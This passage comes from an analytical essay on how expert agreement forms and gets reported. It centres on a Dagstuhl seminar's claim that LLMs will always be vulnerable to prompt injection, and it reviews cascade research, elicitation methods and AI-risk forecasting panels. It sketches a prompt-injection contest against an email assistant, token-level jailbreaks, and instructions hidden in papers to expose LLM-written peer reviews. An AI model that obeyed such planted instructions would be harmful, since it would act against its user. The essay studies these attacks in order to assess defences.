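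The fourth researcher realises that the third would have said no whatever her test had shown, so he learns nothing from her answer. This leaves him in the same position she was in, so he also says no, as does everyone after him. If 40 people speak, all 40 agree, but their agreement is based on only two tests.

If the first two researchers disagree, their answers cancel out and the third is in the position of a first speaker. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one of these pairs agrees. Both members of a pair are right 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is

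0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16 per cent.

If the same 40 people had voted secretly, relying only on their own tests, the majority would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time.

The cascade depends on people giving only their verdicts. If the third researcher had said "I agree with you both, but my own test went the other way", the fourth would have had that evidence as well as his own. A talk that describes an experiment is therefore much less likely to start a cascade than a remark over dinner that some approach is hopeless. How confident people sound also matters. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, measured how people revised their answers to factual questions after seeing someone else's answer and confidence. In their model of a larger group, a single very confident person, or a big enough cluster of people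 who already agreed, could pull the others' opinions towards their own.

### What happens to a group's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied how seeing other people's answers affects estimates when nobody can argue or use their status. They put 144 students in Zurich into separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and asked questions such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006 (the answer was 198). Each student answered every question five times and earned money for getting close. On some questions, the students learned nothing about each other's answers. On others, they saw either the group's average or everyone's individual answers between rounds.

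When students saw the others' answers, their own became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored how central the truth was from 0, if it lay outside the range of the 12 answers, to 6, if half the answers were below it and half above. Seeing other people's answers lowered the score by about one point.

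A short piece of arithmetic shows how this can happen. For any set of estimates,

(average − truth)² = mean of (estimate − truth)² − mean of (estimate − average)².

The left side is the group's error. The first term on the right is the typical individual's error, and the second is the group's diversity. If discussion reduces individual error and diversity by the same amount, the group's error doesn't change.

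Suppose three experts estimate how many attempts an attacker will need to get past a defence, and the true number is 100. They say 70, 90 and 170, which averages 110. They then compare answers, and each moves nine tenths of the way to the average, giving 106, 108 and 116. Each expert is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 110. Someone who asked them after the discussion would hear a narrow range, 106 to 116, that doesn't include the true number, although the original range did.

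This is partly why studies of discussion seem to contradict each other. Some measure whether individuals improve, which they usually do, and others measure whether the group's average improves, which is harder. Even by the second measure, the findings of Lorenz and colleagues are disputed. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls them surprising, because earlier research had found that people estimated better after receiving statistics or arguments from the rest of their group.

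Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the average could improve too. They randomly assigned people to a control group, a decentralised network in which everyone had the same number of connections, or a centralised network in which one person had far more connections than the rest. The average became more accurate in the decentralised networks because people whose first answers were good changed them less. In the example above, if the expert who said 90 had kept that answer while the other two changed theirs as before, the average would have been 104 instead of 110. In the centralised networks, the result depended on whether the most connected person was right.

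A later experiment with financial forecasts did not reproduce this improvement. The groups settled on roughly their starting average, although individual members still became more accurate.

The strongest result in favour of discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), which tested a crowd of 5,180 people at a public event. The participants first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. The average of four groups' answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's separate first answers.

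Having a second try accounted for little of the improvement, since averaging people's second answers to the questions they hadn't discussed cut the error by less than 3 per cent. The researchers could not explain the groups' answers with any of seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. When they repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants most often reported sharing arguments and reasoning together.

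Navajas and colleagues also found that discussion brought people's answers closer together within each group but moved the groups further apart, which they connect with polarisation. Each group drifted in its own direction, so averaging across groups cancelled much of the drift. One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first guesses, and averaging across groups gave an advantage only with three or more groups. The working groups at Dagstuhl each had a different topic. To get this benefit, several groups would have had to discuss separately whether LLMs can ever be secure.

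### When talking helps

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, argues that the property of a network that matters most for the wisdom of crowds is how centralised it is. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, describe this with a simple model. The group's final estimate is

ω × (the influential person's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (everyone's average),

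where ω is 0 if all members have equal influence and 1 if a single person decides everything.

Even moderate centralisation wastes a lot of information. Suppose that 40 experts have independent opinions of equal quality and that ω is one third. The influential expert then has 35 per cent of the total weight, and each of the others has less than 2 per cent. Calculated in the same way as the effective number of experts, the group's final estimate contains only as much information as 7.5 independent opinions. This loss is in addition to any caused by what the experts had in common before they met.

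Centralisation can help, however, when a few people's estimates are wildly wrong. In the Zurich experiment, a few enormous guesses raised the students' average first guess at the number of murders to 838, more than four times the true figure, while the middle guess was 170. A group that mostly followed one student picked at random would probably have done better than one that averaged everyone's guesses equally. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that centralised influence tended to help when the first estimates included a long tail of very high ones, and to hurt when they were spread more evenly. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which the net effect of social influence depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy.

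Ordinary conversation is usually a centralised network, even when everybody in the room can speak to everybody else. According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), talkative or persuasive people gain extra influence in an informal discussion. Whether this helps or harms the group's judgment depends on whether those people know more than the others. If the whole group leans the wrong way from the start, influence leads people to converge on the wrong answer, which makes that answer look more reliable than it is. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that such a group can appear to agree on a value far from the truth.

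The number of people who agree after a discussion is a poor guide to whether the discussion helped. Better guides would be whether anyone brought evidence that the others lacked, and whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who had been wrong.

### A week at Dagstuhl

No study has measured how discussion affected opinions at this seminar, so we can only compare its format with the conditions in the experiments.

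The order of the talks could have pushed participants towards one view. Shumailov's talk on whether AI security is doomed and Wong's on impossibility results both came early in the week, so participants heard pessimistic ideas before they had spent much time in their working groups. Shumailov and Wong were in a similar position to the early speakers in a cascade, but each had a whole talk to give their reasons, which makes a cascade less likely.

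Seniority probably had some effect too. A doctoral student might hesitate to contradict a professor who could one day review the student's papers or job applications. This is partly offset because high-status people are more willing to mention things that nobody else knows. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that others already think well of them, so they have less need to win approval by repeating what everyone agrees on. By the same reasoning, facts known only to junior researchers are especially likely to stay unsaid.

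Participants at Dagstuhl also live and eat together. The evidence that such cohesion harms decisions is weak, and familiarity may even help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a detective problem. When all members had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, but when members had different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did best. People may also be more willing to defend an unpopular idea over a beer than in a lecture room.

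The seminar was quite unlike Janis's cases in other ways. It had four organisers rather than one leader with a favourite plan, and the participants didn't have to decide anything urgently or agree with each other. Esser cites an experiment in which groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Security research also has a strong culture of criticism.

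That culture may have subjected optimistic claims to tougher scrutiny than pessimistic ones, though. Security researchers are experts at finding the flaw in a proposed defence, so if someone at the seminar had said "this defence works", several people would probably have started trying to break it. They would have had nothing to attack in the same way if someone had said "no defence will ever work".

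### From students to specialists

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, and many asked questions hardly anyone cares about. People guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower have no reputation at stake and have not published on the subject. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, groups talked for a minute per question, while the Dagstuhl participants had five days and would meet again at conferences.

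Expertise should protect people to some extent, because specialists know more and are harder to sway. Lorenz and colleagues found that social influence did less damage on easier questions and among people who were more confident of their answers. But whether anyone will ever secure an LLM isn't an easy question even for specialists, and Lorenz and colleagues suspected that herding would be worse on questions with no established answer. The physicians studied by Larson and colleagues were working on problems from their own field, and they still talked mostly about what they all knew, so the hidden-profile finding is the most likely to carry over to a research seminar.

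The encouraging results may carry over less well. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, the average improved because stubborn people tended to be accurate. Among specialists, the most stubborn person could instead be the one who has spent ten years defending a position. Participants in the experiments also gave numerical answers, whereas the Dagstuhl claim is closer to a yes or a no. The psychologist Asher Koriat showed in 2012 that on questions of that kind, the more confident person tends to be right when most people are right, but wrong when most people are wrong.

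The effect of discussion also depends a lot on whether the members can check an argument for themselves. Stasser and Titus deliberately studied questions of judgement, which have no accepted method of showing that an answer is correct. But if Wong presented a proof that a certain kind of defence is impossible, the others could check it line by line, and a junior researcher who found a mistake could change everyone's mind. They couldn't check a forecast about all future language models like that, so their agreement on it would depend much more on who had spoken and what they happened to mention.

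## How formal elicitation methods measure expert agreement

No published record shows how many people at Dagstuhl thought language models would always be vulnerable, how sure they were, or whether the week changed their minds. Organisers can use structured elicitation to find out such things. It is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities that each expert gives privately.

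### Delphi, nominal groups and IDEA

The oldest of these methods is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, devised around 1950. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you*. They estimated how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American ammunition output to a quarter. One expert put the number at 167 and another at 367, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

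*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method in which experts fill in four questionnaires and never meet. After they give their first estimates, the coordinator tells everyone the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invites anyone outside it to change their estimate or defend it. In later rounds, the coordinator circulates the reasons anonymously and collects further revisions. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three features that define the method: anonymous answers, controlled feedback between rounds, and a group opinion expressed as a statistic, so nobody has to draft a statement for the group.

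Dalkey also reported that answers usually converge substantially between rounds. Some of that may be learning, but the procedure also makes it easier to converge, because outliers have to explain their answer or change it, while experts in the middle of the range can simply repeat theirs. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique that RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires.

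The nominal group technique brings people into one room but restricts when they can talk. Members first write down their ideas or estimates in silence. They then read them out in turn while a facilitator lists them, discuss the list, and vote or estimate again in private. The facilitator combines these final answers arithmetically, for instance by averaging them. Because everyone commits to an answer before anyone speaks, an information cascade can't start at that stage.

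The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines parts of both methods. As Hemming describes in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, the organisers recruit a diverse group, and each expert studies the problem alone and gives a private first estimate. The organisers show everyone the results, a facilitator leads a discussion, and the experts then anonymously give second estimates, which the organisers combine. The experts don't have to agree, as the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments.

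To estimate a quantity using IDEA, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. One expert might guess that 40 per cent of attacks will get past a defence, give 20 and 60 as the bounds, and be 60 per cent confident in them. Another might give bounds at 95 per cent confidence, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* converts them to a common confidence level by scaling the distance from the best guess to each bound in proportion. Converting the first expert's range to 90 per cent confidence increases each distance from 20 points to 20 × 90/60 = 30 points, which gives a range of 10 to 70.

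### Comparisons with ordinary meetings

In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi and counted how often it outperformed other methods. Delphi beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It beat a plain average of answers given separately by individuals in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured procedures. These counts favour Delphi, but they don't measure how large the improvements were.

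Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) went further and called traditional meetings an inefficient and ineffective way to make forecasts and decisions. Graefe and Armstrong then ran a larger test, reported in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* (2011), in which 227 people answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. They compared ordinary meetings with nominal groups, Delphi panels and prediction markets, in which participants bet on the answer. Overall, the four methods showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Delphi did better than meetings on two questions and about as well on the other eight. Participants preferred talking in person to communicating through a computer, and liked the markets least.

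The experiment behind that null result had only 11 groups per method, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Graefe and Armstrong also chose a task in which no member held special information, so the failure that hurt the hidden-profile groups most could not occur. Still, it would be wrong to assume that a formal procedure will make experts much more accurate. Its more dependable benefit is a record of what each expert believed before and after the discussion.

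### Cooke's classical model

Delphi, nominal groups and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts first and giving more weight to those who do well. He called this the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe how it helped officials make decisions during a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

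The analyst tests experts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. In LLM security, a seed question might ask what share of attacks succeeded in an unpublished set of tests. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a value that the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 95 per cent chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall in the lowest bin, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest.

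*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, based on Cooke's courses, covers the two scores that he calculates. The calibration score starts from the gap between the fractions *s* that actually fell into the four bins and the fractions *p* that should have:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

An empty bin contributes zero. With *N* seed questions, the score is

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p)),

where χ² is a random variable with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. *C* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

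An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so the second score measures information. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' numbers and the true answer, and extends it a little at both ends. If *wᵢ* is the share of this range that an expert's bin *i* takes up, the information score for the question is

K = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ).

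An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores 0, and narrower estimates score higher. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale. The analyst then averages *K* over the questions and gives each expert a weight proportional to *C* × *K*. Experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

Two hypothetical experts, Ana and Ben, each answer 20 seed questions. On a typical question, where the range runs from 0 to 100, Ana answers 20, 50 and 80, and Ben answers 45, 50 and 55. The true answers fall into Ana's four bins 1, 8, 9 and 2 times, which is close to the ideal. They fall into Ben's 3, 7, 6 and 4 times, so seven fall outside his lowest and highest numbers, when only about two should.

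| | Calibration (C) | Information (K) | C × K | Weight without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 81% |
| Ben | 0.026 | 1.76 | 0.045 | 19% |

Ben's estimates are nearly eight times as informative as Ana's, but they are wrong so often that he gets less than a fifth of the weight. With the common cut-off of 0.05, he gets none. The analyst then uses these weights to average the two experts' probability distributions on the question that matters, whose answer nobody knows.

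Agreement counts for little in the classical model. If 39 experts all give the same badly calibrated answer and the fortieth has a good record, the fortieth can determine the result. Well-calibrated experts seem to be in the minority. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015.

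### Do the weights work on new questions?

In 2008, Robert Clemen raised the concern that the weights might fit only the seed questions. Cooke had mostly compared weighted and unweighted combinations on the same questions used to set the weights, which gives weighting an unfair advantage. Clemen instead left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested the combination on the omitted question. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weighting would occur about 21 per cent of the time.

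In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) objects that testing his model by leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, if the analyst leaves out one of the four questions where the truth was above Ben's range, Ben's calibration score rises from 0.026 to 0.08, because it is now based only on the other 19. He then passes the cut-off and gets some weight in the combination, which the analyst tests on the question he got badly wrong.

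Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used a fairer test on the 33 studies. They set the weights with 80 per cent of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20 per cent, and averaged the results over all the ways of splitting the questions. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, down from 32 when it was tested on the same questions that set the weights. If there were no real difference, a result as good as 26 out of 33 would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

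The weighted combinations scored higher than the unweighted ones on the product of calibration and information. They were about twice as informative, but their calibration score on new questions was only about three quarters as high. That tradeoff is good for an engineer who needs a usable range. It is questionable when the main concern is overconfidence, so anyone asking whether a claim containing the word "always" is too strong has some reason to prefer equal weights, or at least to look at both.

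Long-range forecasting is also a different task from answering seed questions. An expert who accurately predicts next month's test results may have no special insight into what researchers will build in 20 years. Seed questions would still have been useful at Dagstuhl for measuring how strongly the participants' errors were correlated. Without that number, the estimate is only that the forty participants were equivalent to between two and eight independent experts.

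### What counts as consensus

Studies that use formal procedures can still use the word "consensus" loosely. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. About 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition, used in 25 studies, was the percentage of panellists who agreed, and the median threshold was 75 per cent.

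In 86 of the studies, the researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those had set a threshold in advance. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the answers can nearly always find one that the panel has passed. The studies also rarely stopped because the panel had reached consensus. Diamond and colleagues found that 70 ended after a planned number of rounds.

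Even if a study sets its threshold for consensus in advance, it must still decide what the panel has to agree on. In a hypothetical panel of 40 researchers estimating the probability that someone will have secured a language model by 2035, 22 say 2 per cent, ten say 10 per cent and eight say 40 per cent. All 40 agree that it is unlikely. Thirty-two of them, or 80 per cent, put the probability at 10 per cent or below, which passes the usual threshold. But only 22, or 55 per cent, put it below 5 per cent, so there is no consensus that it is nearly impossible. The median is 2 per cent and the mean is 11.6 per cent. A journalist could truthfully report that all the experts thought success was unlikely, or that a fifth of them gave it a 40 per cent chance.

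### Elicitations on AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have used these methods on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024, covering subjects such as health care and manufacturing. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, led the two studies closest to the Dagstuhl question, both on AI-assisted cyberattacks.

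The first study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop. The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven stayed to the end. The researchers told the experts that a criminal group had a 25 per cent chance of creating working malware without AI. For each of five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, the experts then estimated the group's chance if it had a language model that could solve that exercise. They had seven and a half minutes per exercise to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

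The researchers split the experts into two groups and gave both the same material. On the easiest exercise, all seven second estimates were between 25.5 and 30 per cent. On the hardest, the published estimates were 70, 70 and 75 per cent from one group, and 38 and 38 per cent from the other. The group with the higher estimates had come to see such exercises as close to real malware development. The other group thought that real attacks are messier, and that solving isolated puzzles would help criminals only a little. The average of the five estimates is 58 per cent, which is not close to any of them. If the researchers had convened only one of the groups, the experts would have seemed to agree.

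Several experts had also understood the question slightly differently. They asked whether the model had to solve the exercise once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. The researchers excluded two people's answers because those people had misread the question. On the easiest exercise, one expert first estimated 75 per cent, while everyone else estimated 35 or below. After the discussion, that expert's estimate fell to 30. Misunderstandings like these would be hard to notice in a meeting that ended with a general statement and no numbers.

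The follow-up study took much longer. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts and recruited nine, a lower rate than at Dagstuhl, where about half of invitees accept. Formal methods don't correct for that kind of self-selection. The experts estimated how AI would affect each step of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They did this in two rounds, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, led a discussion between the rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the team relied on experts because the links between a model's abilities and real harm are too complex to calculate directly.

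The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the AI they imagined became more capable. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they take their colleagues seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so the experts apparently varied in how much they treated disagreement with the group as a reason for doubt.

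The largest project of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first three surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Panellists can give a range of outcomes as well as a best guess, so the researchers could separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Disagreement accounted for 51 per cent of the total variation.

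One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, one of which had already been solved. The median probability was 60 per cent, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30 per cent and another quarter gave more than 81 per cent. Since everyone gave a number for a specific event with a deadline, the institute can score every forecast once it knows the outcome.

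In the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the median member of the public gave 35 per cent. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's summary consists mostly of medians, so a reader can't tell whether the experts clustered around 62 per cent or split into two camps. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also leads with medians. Its 46 experts in biology and biosecurity put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language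 models gained certain abilities.

The LEAP survey also contained a mistake that anyone writing a questionnaire could make. The institute asked panellists to predict which of three descriptions of AI progress the average panellist would choose in 2030, a question it could score later. The original report treated the answers as the probability that each description would come true. But someone might think rapid progress likely and still expect the panel to call it moderate. The institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed this out. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends asking directly for the probability of progress and adding separate questions that can be scored.

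### Questions for the seminar

The organisers at Dagstuhl could have measured opinion without much extra work. Their timetable already included a survey about open problems, and LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of theirs. The hard part is replacing "always vulnerable to determined adversaries" with something that a referee could check. A contest with fixed rules would do it, for example:

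*An AI assistant can read its user's email and send messages. It completes at least 90 per cent of a published set of ordinary office tasks. For 90 days, at least 500 outside attackers who know how its defences work try prompt injection against it, with up to 10,000 attempts each. The first to make it send a message its user did not ask for wins $1 million. The assistant passes if nobody wins.*

The rule about office tasks prevents an assistant from passing by refusing to do anything, and the prize and the number of attempts say how determined the adversaries are. Each participant would then answer six questions in private:

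1. What is the probability that at least one such contest will have finished by 31 December 2030?
2. If one has, what is the probability that an assistant will have passed by that date?
3. If an assistant has passed, what is the probability that the first to do so used a model that receives instructions and outside text as a single sequence of tokens?
4. If someone runs a contest by that date with the same numbers and prize, but for jailbreaks, what is the probability that a model will have passed it?
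5. What is the lowest attack success rate that an independent tester will have published by 31 December 2027 for prompt injection against an assistant of this kind, with an adaptive attacker making 100 attempts at each goal? Give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, your best guess, and your confidence that the truth lies between the bounds.
6. What is the probability that no system of any design could ever pass the contest in question 2?

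The first question prevents a contest that nobody organises from being mistaken for a failure of defence. The third identifies people who think the problem lies in the present design. The sixth can't be settled by any date, but it directly measures the belief that the word "always" suggests. Someone who merely thinks that nobody has a method yet might answer 3 per cent to question 2 and 5 per cent to question 6, whereas someone who believes that security is impossible in principle would answer close to 0 per cent and close to 100 per cent.

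Participants would first answer on the Sunday evening, before any talks. During the week, a facilitator would show them the anonymous answers and reasons, and several small groups would discuss the questions separately. Everyone would answer again on the Friday, still in private. If the organisers wanted to be able to announce a consensus, they would define it before the first round, perhaps as at least 80 per cent of participants answering less than 5 per cent to question 2.

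They would then publish every answer from both rounds without names, showing each person's two answers side by side, and report how many people left each question blank.

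## How a discussion becomes the sentence "experts agree"

The organisers at Dagstuhl did not collect probability estimates from participants, so outsiders have to rely on what people wrote afterwards. The official report by Günnemann and colleagues makes the participants sound less pessimistic than Blue41's post does.

### The blog post and the official report

The official report contains no vote, and no statement by the organisers or a working group that language models will always be vulnerable. The closest statement is in Wong's summary of his talk on impossibility results, where he wrote that he would show how attackers can always get a model to break its rules with token-level jailbreaks (inputs chosen token by token). He called this an "architectural inevitability of attention", the mechanism today's LLMs use to relate the tokens in a text to each other. This is one speaker's claim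 about jailbreaks in the present design. He also planned to end the talk with "some optimistic discussion" of ways forward.

The benchmark group, which included Shumailov, complained that researchers were stuck in a loop of attack and defence. To break it, the group recommended working on attacks that can beat all existing defences and on defences that are "secure by design". They also thought newer models might be less vulnerable even without added defences. They may have used "secure by design" to mean a secure application with a vulnerable model inside it, which would be compatible with Van hamme's sentence. But if they had just agreed that every LLM will always be vulnerable, they would probably have mentioned it when recommending secure defences.

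The certification group proposed a trustworthiness label for AI systems that might cover, for example, "prompt injection protection". Testers would estimate how likely a user is to come to harm and award a badge. That only makes sense if some systems are much safer than others. This is possible even if security is never complete, but not if all defence is futile.

Van hamme's own group wrote that LLMs have "inherent weaknesses", and listed unpredictable output, hallucinations and privacy leaks. It described attackers ranging from governments to people who cause damage by accident, and suggested scoring each risk by its likelihood and impact. It did not discuss whether a determined attacker always wins. In its post, Blue41 calls the group the "Defenses Working Group" and writes that the company's own approach to modelling threats "became the primary driver for the discussions". The official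 report lists Van hamme only under his university. Blue41 also names Oxford, ETH Zurich and Bosch among the institutions represented, but none of them is on the official list of participants. The mismatch suggests that nobody checked the post against the list, though some participants may have changed jobs.

One group of eight participants did record an agreement. They considered several ways to catch reviewers who get LLMs to write their reviews of scientific papers. Authors could hide instructions in a paper that would expose a reviewer who pasted it into a chatbot, but reviewers who knew about this could easily get round it. Automatic detectors raise false alarms, and a little editing defeats them. The group therefore "converged on the conclusion" that robust detection of such reviews is "not currently feasible".

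This claim is much more careful than the one in the blog post. It specifies the task, applies to the present, and comes with reasons. The group also recorded its disagreements. Many members thought generating a review with an LLM was unacceptable, while others argued that only the review's quality mattered.

The participants may still have agreed informally that LLMs will always be vulnerable. Günnemann and colleagues compiled their report mostly from signed talk summaries and group reports, so a view that everyone expressed over dinner would probably be left out. The Friday discussion of future research has no write-up of its own, and some participants may have thought the point too obvious to write down. Van hamme was there and may well have heard many people say something similar. They are less likely to have agreed on the word "always", because a group that had settled such a large question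 would have had good reason to put it in the report.

### What the reporters had to gain

Blue41 sells software that learns how an AI application normally behaves and raises an alarm when it does something else. After presenting the consensus, Blue41's post has a section on what developers must do "and how Blue41 helps", and it ends by inviting readers to book an introduction. Blue41 also predicts that guardrails "will continue to fail". If guardrails became reliable, fewer companies would need a product that watches for the attacks they missed.

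This gives Blue41 a reason to report a consensus, which makes its report weaker evidence but doesn't make it false. Suppose a neutral note-taker would write "the consensus was clear" 60 per cent of the time if there had been a clear consensus and 6 per cent of the time if there had not, a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone with a product to sell might write it 90 per cent of the time if there had been one and 30 per cent of the time if there had not, a ratio of 3. A reader who thought a clear consensus was 50 per cent likely should raise that to 91 per cent after reading the neutral note, but only to 75 per cent after reading the seller's.

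The seller's sentence is still evidence of a consensus, unless he would have been just as likely to write it without one. These numbers are invented, and they concern only whether the participants agreed, not whether they were right.

It is also possible that Van hamme co-founded a monitoring company because he had already concluded that filters would fail. In that case he was probably sincere, but readers learn more from his post about what he thought before the seminar than about what happened there. He was also open about describing only two of the six working groups, which he chose because they "stood out for their alignment with Blue41's approach".

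A statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest. OpenAI wants people to use its browser agent, so it had a reason not to write that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. But a company can also gain by lowering its customers' expectations. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* criticizes OpenAI on these grounds for comparing prompt injection to online scams. It argues that people can learn to spot scams, which exploit human weaknesses, whereas only the developer can fix the technical flaw in the model that prompt injection exploits. Equating the two therefore shifts responsibility onto users, the article argues, or at least suggests that it's acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

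The criticism is partly fair, because OpenAI asks users to stay logged out of websites where possible, check what the agent is about to do, and avoid vague instructions such as telling it to deal with their email. But most of its post is about work OpenAI does itself, such as training a model to find new attacks and then training the agent to resist them. The comparison could be right about how long the problem will last even if it is wrong about who should deal with it.

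Other people who write about the problem also have interests. A government adviser gets more blame for failing to warn of a danger than for exaggerating one. News sites need stories that attract readers. Academics benefit when a problem looks serious and unsolved, though perhaps not when it looks hopeless, since hopeless research is hard to fund.

### How "may never" became "permanent"

Two expert statements were widely reported in December 2025, and journalists could keep or drop the qualifications in each. On 8 December, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". The most important qualification is the comparison with SQL injection, because a defence against prompt injection could be much less thorough than parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection,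 and still prevent most attacks.

TechRadar's headline, *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, kept the "might" but cut the comparison. It quoted from a later sentence of David C's, which ended "in the same way". Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) dropped the "may" as well. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* went furthest, and its headline is very close to the sentence from Dagstuhl. The article's first paragraph says only that the tools "may always" have the flaw, but a few paragraphs later it calls the problem "impossible to eliminate entirely".

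David C is partly responsible for this, because he also wrote some less hedged sentences. He wrote of prompt injection that "the risk can't be mitigated" and told security teams that no product could fully mitigate it, so an editor could find a short headline in his text. But he had presented the stronger claim as his own argument, with the words "I'd argue", and the headlines attributed it to the agency.

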